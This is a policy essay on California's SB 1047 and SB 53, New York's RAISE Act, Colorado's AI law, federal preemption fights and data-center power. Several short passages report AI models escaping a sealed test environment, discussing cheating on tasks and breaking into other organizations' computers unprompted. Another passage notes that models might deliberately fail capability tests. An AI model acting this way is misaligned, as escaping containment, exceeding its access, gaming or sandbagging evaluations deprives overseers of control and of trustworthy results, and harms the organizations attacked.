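The campaign in Congress began with Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. She wrote to Wiener on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On August 15 she and seven colleagues wrote to Newsom, and a later letter lists all eight signers (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

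Tech-district members led the opposition, but only three of the eight members represented Silicon Valley: Lofgren, Khanna and Anna Eshoo. Scott Peters is from San Diego and Ami Bera from the Sacramento area, while Nanette Barragán, Tony Cárdenas and J. Luis Correa represented districts in and around Los Angeles. They also differed in ideology. Khanna is an economic populist, while Correa belonged to the Blue Dogs.

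In a separate statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), Khanna agreed that AI needed legislation but said the bill would be ineffective, punish "individual entrepreneurs and small businesses", and hurt California's spirit of innovation. Two years later, he proposed licensing frontier models.

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, issued her own statement against the bill the same week, making many of the same points as the letter, which she did not sign. She later called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" on KQED, a San Francisco public radio station. Politico had reported that Wiener might one day run against her daughter to succeed her in the House, but Pelosi denied that elections had anything to do with her position.

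The Assembly amended the bill substantially around the time of the August 15 letter, so some of the signers' complaints concerned an earlier version. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on August 19, to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas. They still wanted legislators to reject the bill, although they welcomed its whistleblower protections, its new public reporting requirements and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

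### Could anyone test for these dangers?

Lofgren first objected that the science was too young. She told Wiener that developers had no standardized way to establish whether a model could cause a critical harm, and the bill relied on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not yet exist. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes the August 15 letter as describing methods for understanding and reducing AI risks as "still in their infancy."

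Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that the institute had just issued a detailed draft, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul that they would run such tests. He added that legislators who waited for complete standards would never pass anything. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the eight signers in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require developers to follow the institute's guidance. The final text supports him, because it required them only to "consider" that guidance.

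Lofgren was right that the tests were weak. In 2026 OpenAI's models got out of the company's sealed test environment and also discussed how to cheat on their tasks. But weak tests are a poor reason to let companies skip testing, since a company that knows little about its model has more reason to examine it. Her objection is stronger against the bill's penalties, because a judge would have struggled to decide what reasonable care meant while specialists disagreed about the tests. The bill suggested comparing a company with its peers, but that would have worked badly if they were all careless.

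### Were the harms speculative?

Lofgren also complained that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and did little about existing harms such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. She and Eshoo preferred to prevent biological or chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools an attacker would need.

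Wiener said he was legislating about risks such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banks, not about *Terminator*. He said national security experts and the developers themselves took these risks seriously. He also said that Congress often covers a subject in one large bill, while California's legislature usually considers each proposal separately. Legislators had started the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending. He listed nine, including several on deepfakes and one requiring impact assessments for automated decisions.

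Wiener's answer on deepfakes and discrimination was sound, because passing SB 1047 would not have prevented legislators from passing the other bills. Lofgren's doubts about catastrophe were more reasonable in 2024 than they are now. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have since broken into other organizations' computers without any person telling them to, which is the kind of conduct the bill's definition of a safety incident described. If OpenAI's models had met the bill's size thresholds, the company would arguably have had to report its models' attack within 72 hours of learning of it. The attacks fell far short of the bill's definition of critical harm, so they do not prove that AI will cause mass casualties.

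### What would happen to open-weight models?

Small companies and university researchers often build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. Lofgren feared that developers would stop publishing their models' weights if they faced liability for what strangers did with them. She thought a compulsory kill switch would make matters worse, since no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that someone else could turn off. In their August 19 letter, she and Eshoo added that less openness would entrench the largest companies. Even if only those companies had to comply, they could use their influence over the regulator to protect their position.

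The kill-switch complaint was inaccurate. As Wiener told her, the bill did not require developers to be able to shut down copies they no longer possessed. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misdescribed both the shutdown rule and which developers the bill covered. Because of the $100 million threshold, the small businesses Khanna worried about would rarely have had duties of their own.

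The concern about liability was better founded. The bill required developers to plan for what other people might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. A company that has published a model's weights cannot watch for abuse or cut off a customer, so it would have needed to be much more confident that the model was safe before releasing it. Some developers would probably have kept their most capable models closed.

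Whether that would have been a fault depends on what the models could do. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended monitoring the risks of open weights rather than restricting them for the time being. This was a sensible reading of the evidence about the models then available, but the bill was also meant to cover later, more capable ones. This objection has held up best of the five, because any rule that holds developers responsible for foreseeable misuse will be hardest on those who cannot withdraw a model after releasing it.

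### Was this a job for Congress?

Lofgren and Eshoo had opposed federal preemption of California's privacy laws and clean-air rules. They thought frontier AI was different because it reached across the country and only the federal government could negotiate rules with other nations. They also argued that a developer barred from publishing a model in California could publish it in another state, and Californians would still download it.

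Wiener replied that, apart from a law to ban TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data." He also said the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it built its models, which answers much of the objection about publishing elsewhere. Gandhi told the signers that if they disliked state rules, they could write a federal law to preempt them.

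After the veto, Lofgren said Congress and the Biden administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the members who had sought the veto to lead on a federal law, beginning with the whistleblower protections they had said they supported (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). By December 2026, Congress had still not passed a safety law for frontier AI.

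Rejecting SB 1047 in 2024 in favor of a federal law assumed that Congress would act reasonably soon. A federal law may still be better than fifty state ones, but by 2025 some California Democrats were defending state AI laws against a proposed federal moratorium, as the Office of Rep. Matsui's *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues Opposing AI Moratorium Reconciliation Bill* records.

### Would companies leave?

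Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate in other states or decline to release models in California. She cited Meta, which had recently withheld some models from Europe because of regulation there.

Wiener said opponents had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and had been wrong. Moving its headquarters would not exempt a company from the bill unless it also stopped doing business in California, then the world's fifth-largest economy. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of Silicon Valley, who thought the region would survive reasonable regulation with a small compliance burden.

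California has since adopted safety rules for frontier AI, and most of the leading American companies are still based there. This counts against the prediction of an exodus, although the rules are much lighter than SB 1047. Lofgren's Meta example raises the more plausible danger of delayed products. A company can delay a product without moving, so customers in a regulated market may wait longer than others for a new model. Legislators who dismiss talk of relocation should still take that risk seriously.

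### Newsom's veto and the law he signed a year later

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) disagreed with the members of Congress on two points. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

He objected mainly to which models the bill covered. Regulating only the largest and most expensive ones, he wrote, could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions.

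The bill is too narrow according to one of these complaints and too broad according to the other. The two are consistent if a law should regulate models by how people use them, with stricter rules for a small system running a power plant than for a large one summarizing emails. That approach suits hiring software well, but it would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, which happened during OpenAI's own tests.

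Newsom convened a group of AI experts to recommend a better approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener used their recommendations to write SB 53. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes the bill as a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

McGuireWoods (2025) and Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explain the main duties under California's AI safety disclosure law, and Governor of California (2025) summarizes how the state enforces and updates it.

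| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with a redacted copy published | Large developers must publish one |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed once the developer posts a transparency report |
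| Shutdown ability | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required; large developers must describe any outside evaluations |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Enforcement | Penalties tied to training cost, damages and court orders | Civil penalties |
| Changes to the compute threshold | A state agency sets a new one each year | A state department recommends changes |

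In SB 53, Wiener gave up the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the liability that came with it. This dealt with most of Lofgren's worry about open-weight models, because a developer that publishes its weights has to disclose what it knows about the risks but does not have to guarantee what others will do with the model. It also made immature testing less of an obstacle, since a company can honestly report that its tests were inconclusive. But SB 53 gives California no power to stop a company from releasing a model after publishing a frightening risk assessment.

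### Auditors in 2026

California returned to outside audits on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations that can verify AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

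CIO Dive describes California's new AI laws as a framework for companies that want or need an assessment, so CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, makes them sound stronger than they are. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the framework was a first step toward a system in which more audits might be compulsory. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026 and had the state issue binding standards for auditors a year later. The new laws build the auditing profession first, which responds to Lofgren's point about immature standards but also lets frontier developers go without an audit for years.

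OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Three weeks later Newsom signed more AI laws, this time on worker protection (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

### The compute threshold

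SB 1047 and SB 53 both use a computing threshold, 10²⁶ operations, because a developer can estimate before training begins how much computing a model will need, while nobody can test the model yet. Legislators assumed that the most capable models would take the most computing to train.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on that assumption on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that better methods had contributed more than additional computing to recent capability gains, and that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models had usually been too high.

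A model can be among the most capable in the world without being a "frontier model" under California law. If Anthropic had trained even one model above SB 53's computing threshold, the law would still apply to the company and require it to publish a safety plan. But the requirement to post a transparency report before release applies to each model separately, so most of the 2026 Claude models may have been exempt. The exact number depends on how Anthropic counts the computing used to train each one. SB 53 includes computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results, so a total that left those out would be too low. Outsiders cannot easily check the total, especially if their own estimates have been wrong.

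Newsom's 2024 warning about a false sense of security looks more convincing after Kaplan's post. However, Newsom was concerned about small, specialized models, while Anthropic's models are general-purpose systems at or near the frontier.

SB 1047 would have had the same problem, and its yearly updates would have solved only part of it. Starting in 2027, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. Suppose that 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. A model that needed half as many would cost $50 million, and the law would not cover it however low the agency set the compute threshold. SB 53 has no cost threshold, so the Legislature could cover more models by lowering the compute threshold alone. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but legislators would have to pass them.

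OpenAI has asked Congress for "capability-based" requirements, which would apply to a model based on what it can do. These would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but coverage would depend on tests that developers can run only after at least some training, and that a model might learn to fail on purpose. California could instead cover every model from a company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. That rule would be easier to apply before training, but it would cover some harmless models and miss a dangerous one from a small laboratory.

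## Why do these Democrats distrust state AI laws, and how far would they override them?

Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo opposed SB 1047 partly because they wanted Congress to write the rules for frontier AI. Congress has not done so, but California and New York have adopted safety laws for frontier developers, and Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. Critics call the result a patchwork of state laws that a company selling across the country has to follow all at once. Few Democrats want to remove these laws without replacing them. The harder choice for centrists is how much state law Congress should override in exchange for a federal law.

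### The case for one national rule

State laws can differ without conflicting. If one state requires a company to report a safety incident within 15 days and another within 72 hours, the company can report to both within 72 hours. But it has a problem if two states require different tests of the same model, or if one forbids what the other requires. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, thought such conflicts were plausible but found that none had yet appeared. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow. For example, twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images.

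Carmakers went through a similar fight in the 1960s. They opposed California's first limits on exhaust, then argued that California was a special case. Once New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits, the industry asked for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode the other states but let California seek permission to keep stricter rules, and carmakers found two standards manageable. Fu and Phillips-Robins think uniform rules make the most sense for developing large models, because a company trains one model at great expense and sells it everywhere. This supports Lofgren's view that frontier AI differs from privacy and clean air, issues on which she defended California's right to its own laws.

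Having to follow many separate laws hurts small firms most, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If lawyers and paperwork for one law cost $200,000 a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 10 percent for a startup that brings in $2 million. The state safety laws for frontier AI largely avoid this problem by putting their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

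In late 2025, supporters of preemption cited a forecast of savings in the federal budget. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, S&P Global (2025) reported. The savings would come from cheaper procurement and from taxes on an AI productivity boom, and the total depends heavily on how much state laws would otherwise slow that boom. The estimate does not measure what companies spend on compliance. The group's chief economist recommended preemption as a policy that aligns "innovation, abundance and fiscal responsibility."

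Supporters of preemption also object to one large state making policy for the whole country. Defenders of state laws often reply that companies can follow the strictest rule everywhere. That is practical, but it would still leave Texans living under a rule that only Californians had a say in, which is what supporters of preemption object to. It also undercuts the argument that states should be free to experiment, because companies would follow the same rule in all fifty states.

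Congress has sometimes restrained a single state. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and President Obama signed a bill overriding it less than a month after it took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins say this was justified because Vermont stood alone, experts widely thought the rule was mistaken, and about half the states were considering similar bills. SB 53 doesn't fit this pattern well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the leading House draft of 2026 closely tracked the California, New York and Illinois measures, which suggests its sponsors didn't think those measures were badly flawed.

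National security is the best reason for a federal role. Federal agencies have information about weapons and cyberattacks that state officials are not allowed to see. The federal government can also gather scarce experts in one place, as it did at the Food and Drug Administration. But a state law requiring companies to publish safety plans does not interfere with federal testing, and federal expertise does not make federal review mandatory. The reviews of new frontier models that President Trump ordered shortly before June 2026 were voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

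These arguments support replacing fifty state laws with a good federal law, but they are a much weaker case for having no law at all. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice" (Whitford 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). Congress has rarely preempted state laws without setting a federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar states from legislating in a field unless a federal scheme also regulates the private companies in it, so a ban on state laws without federal rules might not survive in court.

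In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argues that federal and state governments have always divided responsibility for a new technology gradually, over decades. When Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" in 1978, it left them in charge of airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. Nobody could have drawn that line a few years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Following this precedent for AI would require a Congress that legislates often. Bullock concedes that polarization has made a series of narrow bills harder to pass, and that early state rules can become entrenched before Congress corrects them.

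### How many state laws bind frontier developers?

State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, a total supporters of preemption like to cite, but most such bills never become law. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) counted only 26 laws enacted that year that imposed broad mandates on private companies. By June 2026, only legislators in California, New York and Illinois had passed a safety law written for frontier developers.

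Frontier developers do have other state laws to follow. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of the data they used to train their models, and its SB 942 deals partly with watermarks that identify AI-made content. States also apply their ordinary consumer-protection and discrimination laws to AI companies. Complying with these laws takes real work, but far less than one would expect from the number of bills introduced.

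### Jared Polis and Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the patchwork's reputation. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made or substantially influenced important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, rent to them or give them medical treatment. It called for impact assessments and risk-management programs, and a developer could be liable if it did not take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination. The act put duties on developers before anyone had used their software, whereas courts usually deal with discrimination after it has happened and mostly hold the employer or landlord responsible.

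Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed the bill with reservations, then spent two years urging legislators to revise it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). He called a special session in August 2025, but legislators could not agree on changes, so they postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.

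Polis also publicly supported the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that wants stronger state AI laws. Forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium, including Colorado's, Phil Weiser. Polis went further than any other governor in this wing of the party by backing a federal bill that would have stopped his state from enforcing a law he had signed.

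The Trump administration then criticized Colorado's law in a December 2025 executive order, saying it would push AI systems to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups, according to LexBlog. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and the Justice Department intervened on the company's side. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Four days later legislators introduced a replacement that drew on the work of a group Polis had convened the previous fall. Polis signed it on May 14, before any court had decided whether the original law was constitutional.

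Colorado's new law requires notices, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools materially influence an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that legislators dropped the duty to prevent discrimination and the impact assessments. A developer is now liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. That helps companies that make general-purpose models, because customers may use the models in ways the companies never planned. EPIC objects that the law exempts many industries and does not let people sue companies that violate their rights.

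Polis's office said the bill would help keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but the state may be unable to enforce it then because, LawFuel reports, the court's stay on the original law also covers its replacement. The stay lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on a motion that xAI will file only once the state has finished writing its regulations.

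Supporters of preemption can fairly point out that companies spent two years preparing for requirements that never took effect. Supporters of state authority can point out that Colorado rewrote its own law without help from Congress, and that few states copied the original. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed one before passing it. Either way, Colorado's experience is a poor argument against frontier safety laws, because its act was mainly about bias.

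### Kathy Hochul and the RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the current law. Much like SB 1047, it would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it the following year.

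The amendments removed the ban on releases, replaced the training-cost threshold with California's revenue threshold of $500 million, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Much of the remaining text follows SB 53. Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the two states while the federal government failed to act.

New York kept some requirements of its own. A large developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A company can satisfy both states by using the shorter deadline. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these companies.

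Hochul and Polis both weakened AI laws that their legislatures had written, but they dealt with the patchwork of state laws differently. Polis wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, while Hochul brought New York's law close to California's and kept the state's power to enforce it. Her approach answers most of the complaint about conflicting duties, but to match California, New York gave up the provision that would have let it act against a dangerous release.

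### The same law under a floor, a ceiling and a moratorium

If Congress required frontier developers to report incidents within 15 days but did not require outside audits, the effect on the RAISE Act would depend heavily on the kind of preemption Congress chose.

| Federal choice | New York's 72-hour deadline | A new audit requirement in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Remains, because it is stricter than the federal one | Allowed |
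| Ceiling | Gives way to the 15-day deadline | Forbidden |
| Moratorium with no federal rule | New York cannot enforce it, and no federal deadline takes its place | New York cannot enforce it until the moratorium ends |

Under a federal floor, companies still have to track fifty state legislatures. A ceiling gives them one rule, which could be stronger or weaker than the state laws it replaces. If Congress writes a strict ceiling, people in the 47 states without a frontier safety law gain protection, and New Yorkers may lose very little. A moratorium gives companies certainty for a fixed period but gives the public no new protection. States could enforce their laws again after it ends.

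### Two attempts to block the states in 2025

The House passed its version of the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. With a few exceptions, it would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Senators shortened the ban to five years, added exceptions and tied it to new federal broadband money. After Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew from a compromise, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

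Every Senate Democrat voted to strip out the moratorium, including centrists such as Mark Warner of Virginia and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. The vote shows that no Senate Democrat would accept this moratorium, but it is weaker evidence of their views on preemption in general, because the provision offered no federal safety rule in return.

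Republican leaders tried again that November, using the defense bill that Congress has to pass every year. On December 2 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Lawmakers left the provision out, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported, so this time centrist Democrats did not have to take a position in a roll-call vote.

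The party's mainstream policy organizations were more outspoken. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic leadership, attacked preemption in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). Bullock wrote at the time that one or two influential Democrats in Congress still considered preemption a priority. He added that Republicans would eventually have to bargain with Democrats, because a bill outside the special budget process needs 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans had only 53.

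### The White House acts alone

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order of December 11, 2025 relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. This added another unrelated condition to a program that Derek Thompson criticized for having them.

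The order called for a bill that would override state AI laws except those on child safety, data-center infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. He was right about the order itself, but a state may retreat while a lawsuit is still undecided, as Colorado did. Hochul did not retreat and signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order.

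On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." It also called for laws on children's safety, intellectual property and free speech (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) gave the framework little chance in Congress, partly because the Iran war and a fight over government funding had filled the calendar.

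In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override any conflicting parts of a law like Colorado's original AI Act, which the state had already replaced. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission cannot preempt state law, and by late November no court had ruled on the proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

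### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, joined the release. Peters had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 two years earlier. He and Trahan both belong to the New Democrat Coalition.

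The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people used or deployed AI, so Colorado could have kept most of its rules for employers and lenders. Trahan's office said that AB 2013 and part of SB 942 would be overridden. It also said that Congress would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

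The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report most incidents within 15 days. They would also have had to hire outside auditors to check their compliance twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, would have licensed the auditors. Violations could have cost $1 million a day. The draft was stricter on audits and penalties than either SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, although New York would have lost its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

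Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and complained that the draft would turn the states' existing minimum standards into a federal maximum while the technology was changing quickly. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The commission's founding co-chairs included Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, one of the most business-friendly Democrats in the House, so centrist Democrats disagreed with one another as well as with the party's left.

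Unions, civil society groups and parts of the industry also disliked the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort but thought the audits were too aggressive and might expose trade secrets. The White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Four days after the release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration was negotiating its own preemption package with Blackburn, centered on protections for children and creators, and that the House draft was unlikely to be the basis for AI policy in that Congress.

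In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. The year before, he had argued that Congress should override only the kinds of state law it was replacing. The draft did not meet that standard, because its main safety duties concerned catastrophic risk at the largest companies, but it would also have overridden California's rule on training data.

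The three-year limit partly answered Carson, because states could have resumed enforcement if Congress did nothing more. But the draft would also have ended the federal center's authority after three years. Unless Congress renewed the center in time, the government would have lost the body that licensed the auditors just as companies became subject to state laws again.

Congress never voted on the draft. On July 23, a week after the Hugging Face announcement, the same six members introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the Frontier Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action after its referral to two House committees that day. Its preemption is narrower than the draft's. The bill would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave alone generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules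 for businesses that use AI. This fits Bullock's principle much better, because Congress would write its own rules in each area where it barred new state ones.

Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives the Democratic sponsors' reasons for backing the bill. Trahan said developers would have "a single, clear national standard." Peters said he had backed the June draft to get a better bill out of it, and preferred uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork." Subramanyam sounded more worried than either. He called frontier AI a "four-alarm fire" and the bill imperfect, but wanted something that could become law in that Congress. He seems to have accepted preemption to reach a quick agreement with Republicans.

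### What the midterms changed

The quick agreement never came, and the elections made it less necessary. While Republicans ran the House, a Democrat who wanted a federal safety law needed a Republican chairman to bring it up, and preemption was the obvious offer. From January, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings. Lofgren, who is seeking to chair the Science Committee, told Reuters that Democrats would write "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation" (carried by Claims Journal as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). Trahan's staff said she would pursue independent evaluations of leading models and clearer liability for companies.

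On November 19 Trahan also changed her position on state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that a new outline of the Frontier Act from her office calls for "floor preemption", which would override only the weaker state laws. In June she had proposed overriding every state law that specifically regulates AI development, including stricter ones.

Trump can still veto whatever the new majorities pass. He said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes and every Democrat is in favor, Democrats need about 32 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a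 veto to push Democrats toward lighter rules. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass, as Republicans tried to do with the defense bill in 2025.

If Congress deadlocks, SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law unless a court strikes them down, so companies that want a single federal rule have good reason to offer more in return for it. But Democrats who took the summer's incidents seriously also have reason to want a federal law soon, because neither state law can stop a company from releasing a model it knows to be dangerous.

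A federal floor gives Republicans and the industry little of what they wanted from preemption, since companies would still have to follow stricter state laws. It can also be unclear which law is stricter. New York requires incident reports sooner than the June draft did, but does not require the draft's twice-yearly audits. If a court compared the laws one provision at a time, a company would have to meet both New York's deadline and the federal audit rule. If it compared them as a whole, it might decide that New York's law was weaker and set all of it aside.

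The Frontier Act expires with the outgoing Congress on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Peters praised the July bill for replacing a patchwork of state laws with uniform standards. Trahan's new version would leave some of those laws in place, and she will need votes from Peters and many like-minded members.

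## Why did these Democrats back data centers and new power supply, and who pays?

An AI data center is a warehouse of computers that companies use to train models and run them for customers. Many new ones need 100 to 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized city, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI's Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*. Pro-innovation Democrats mostly welcomed data centers until voters began to blame the centers for rising electricity bills. The party then had to decide how quickly government should let companies build, and which customers should pay for the extra power plants and lines.

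### The case for building

When computing capacity is scarce, its price rises and the largest companies outbid startups and university laboratories, much as rich tenants outbid poor ones in a city with too few homes. Some members of both parties back the CREATE AI Act, which would make permanent a federal program that lends computing power and data to researchers who cannot afford their own, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Voters want relief from rising power bills*. Someone still has to build and power the computers, and many Democrats would rather that happened in the United States than in China.

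Data centers appeal to governors because they bring construction work and tax revenue and need few public services. Building-trades unions, an important Democratic constituency, see the boom as a major source of work. But most of the construction jobs end when the building opens, and a finished data center employs few people for its size. Many states also exempt data center equipment from sales tax to attract projects, so a county may gain revenue while the state gives some up.

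Derek Thompson also had a political reason to back data centers. He said on a podcast that the United States and friendly countries should build many of them, which would require a different attitude to energy permits. In a passage the Revolving Door Project quotes, he hoped AI's demand for power could be "the horse that pulls the cart of permitting reform for clean energy." Clean-energy developers had wanted faster permits for years. Technology companies have more money and influence, so if they needed power urgently, Congress might change the law for everyone.

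But a company in a hurry will take whatever power it can get first. More than three-quarters of the on-site power developers are now adding at data centers comes from natural gas, The New Republic reports. Some abundance groups accept this. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended an "all of the above" strategy that would lower the cost of investing in every type of energy.

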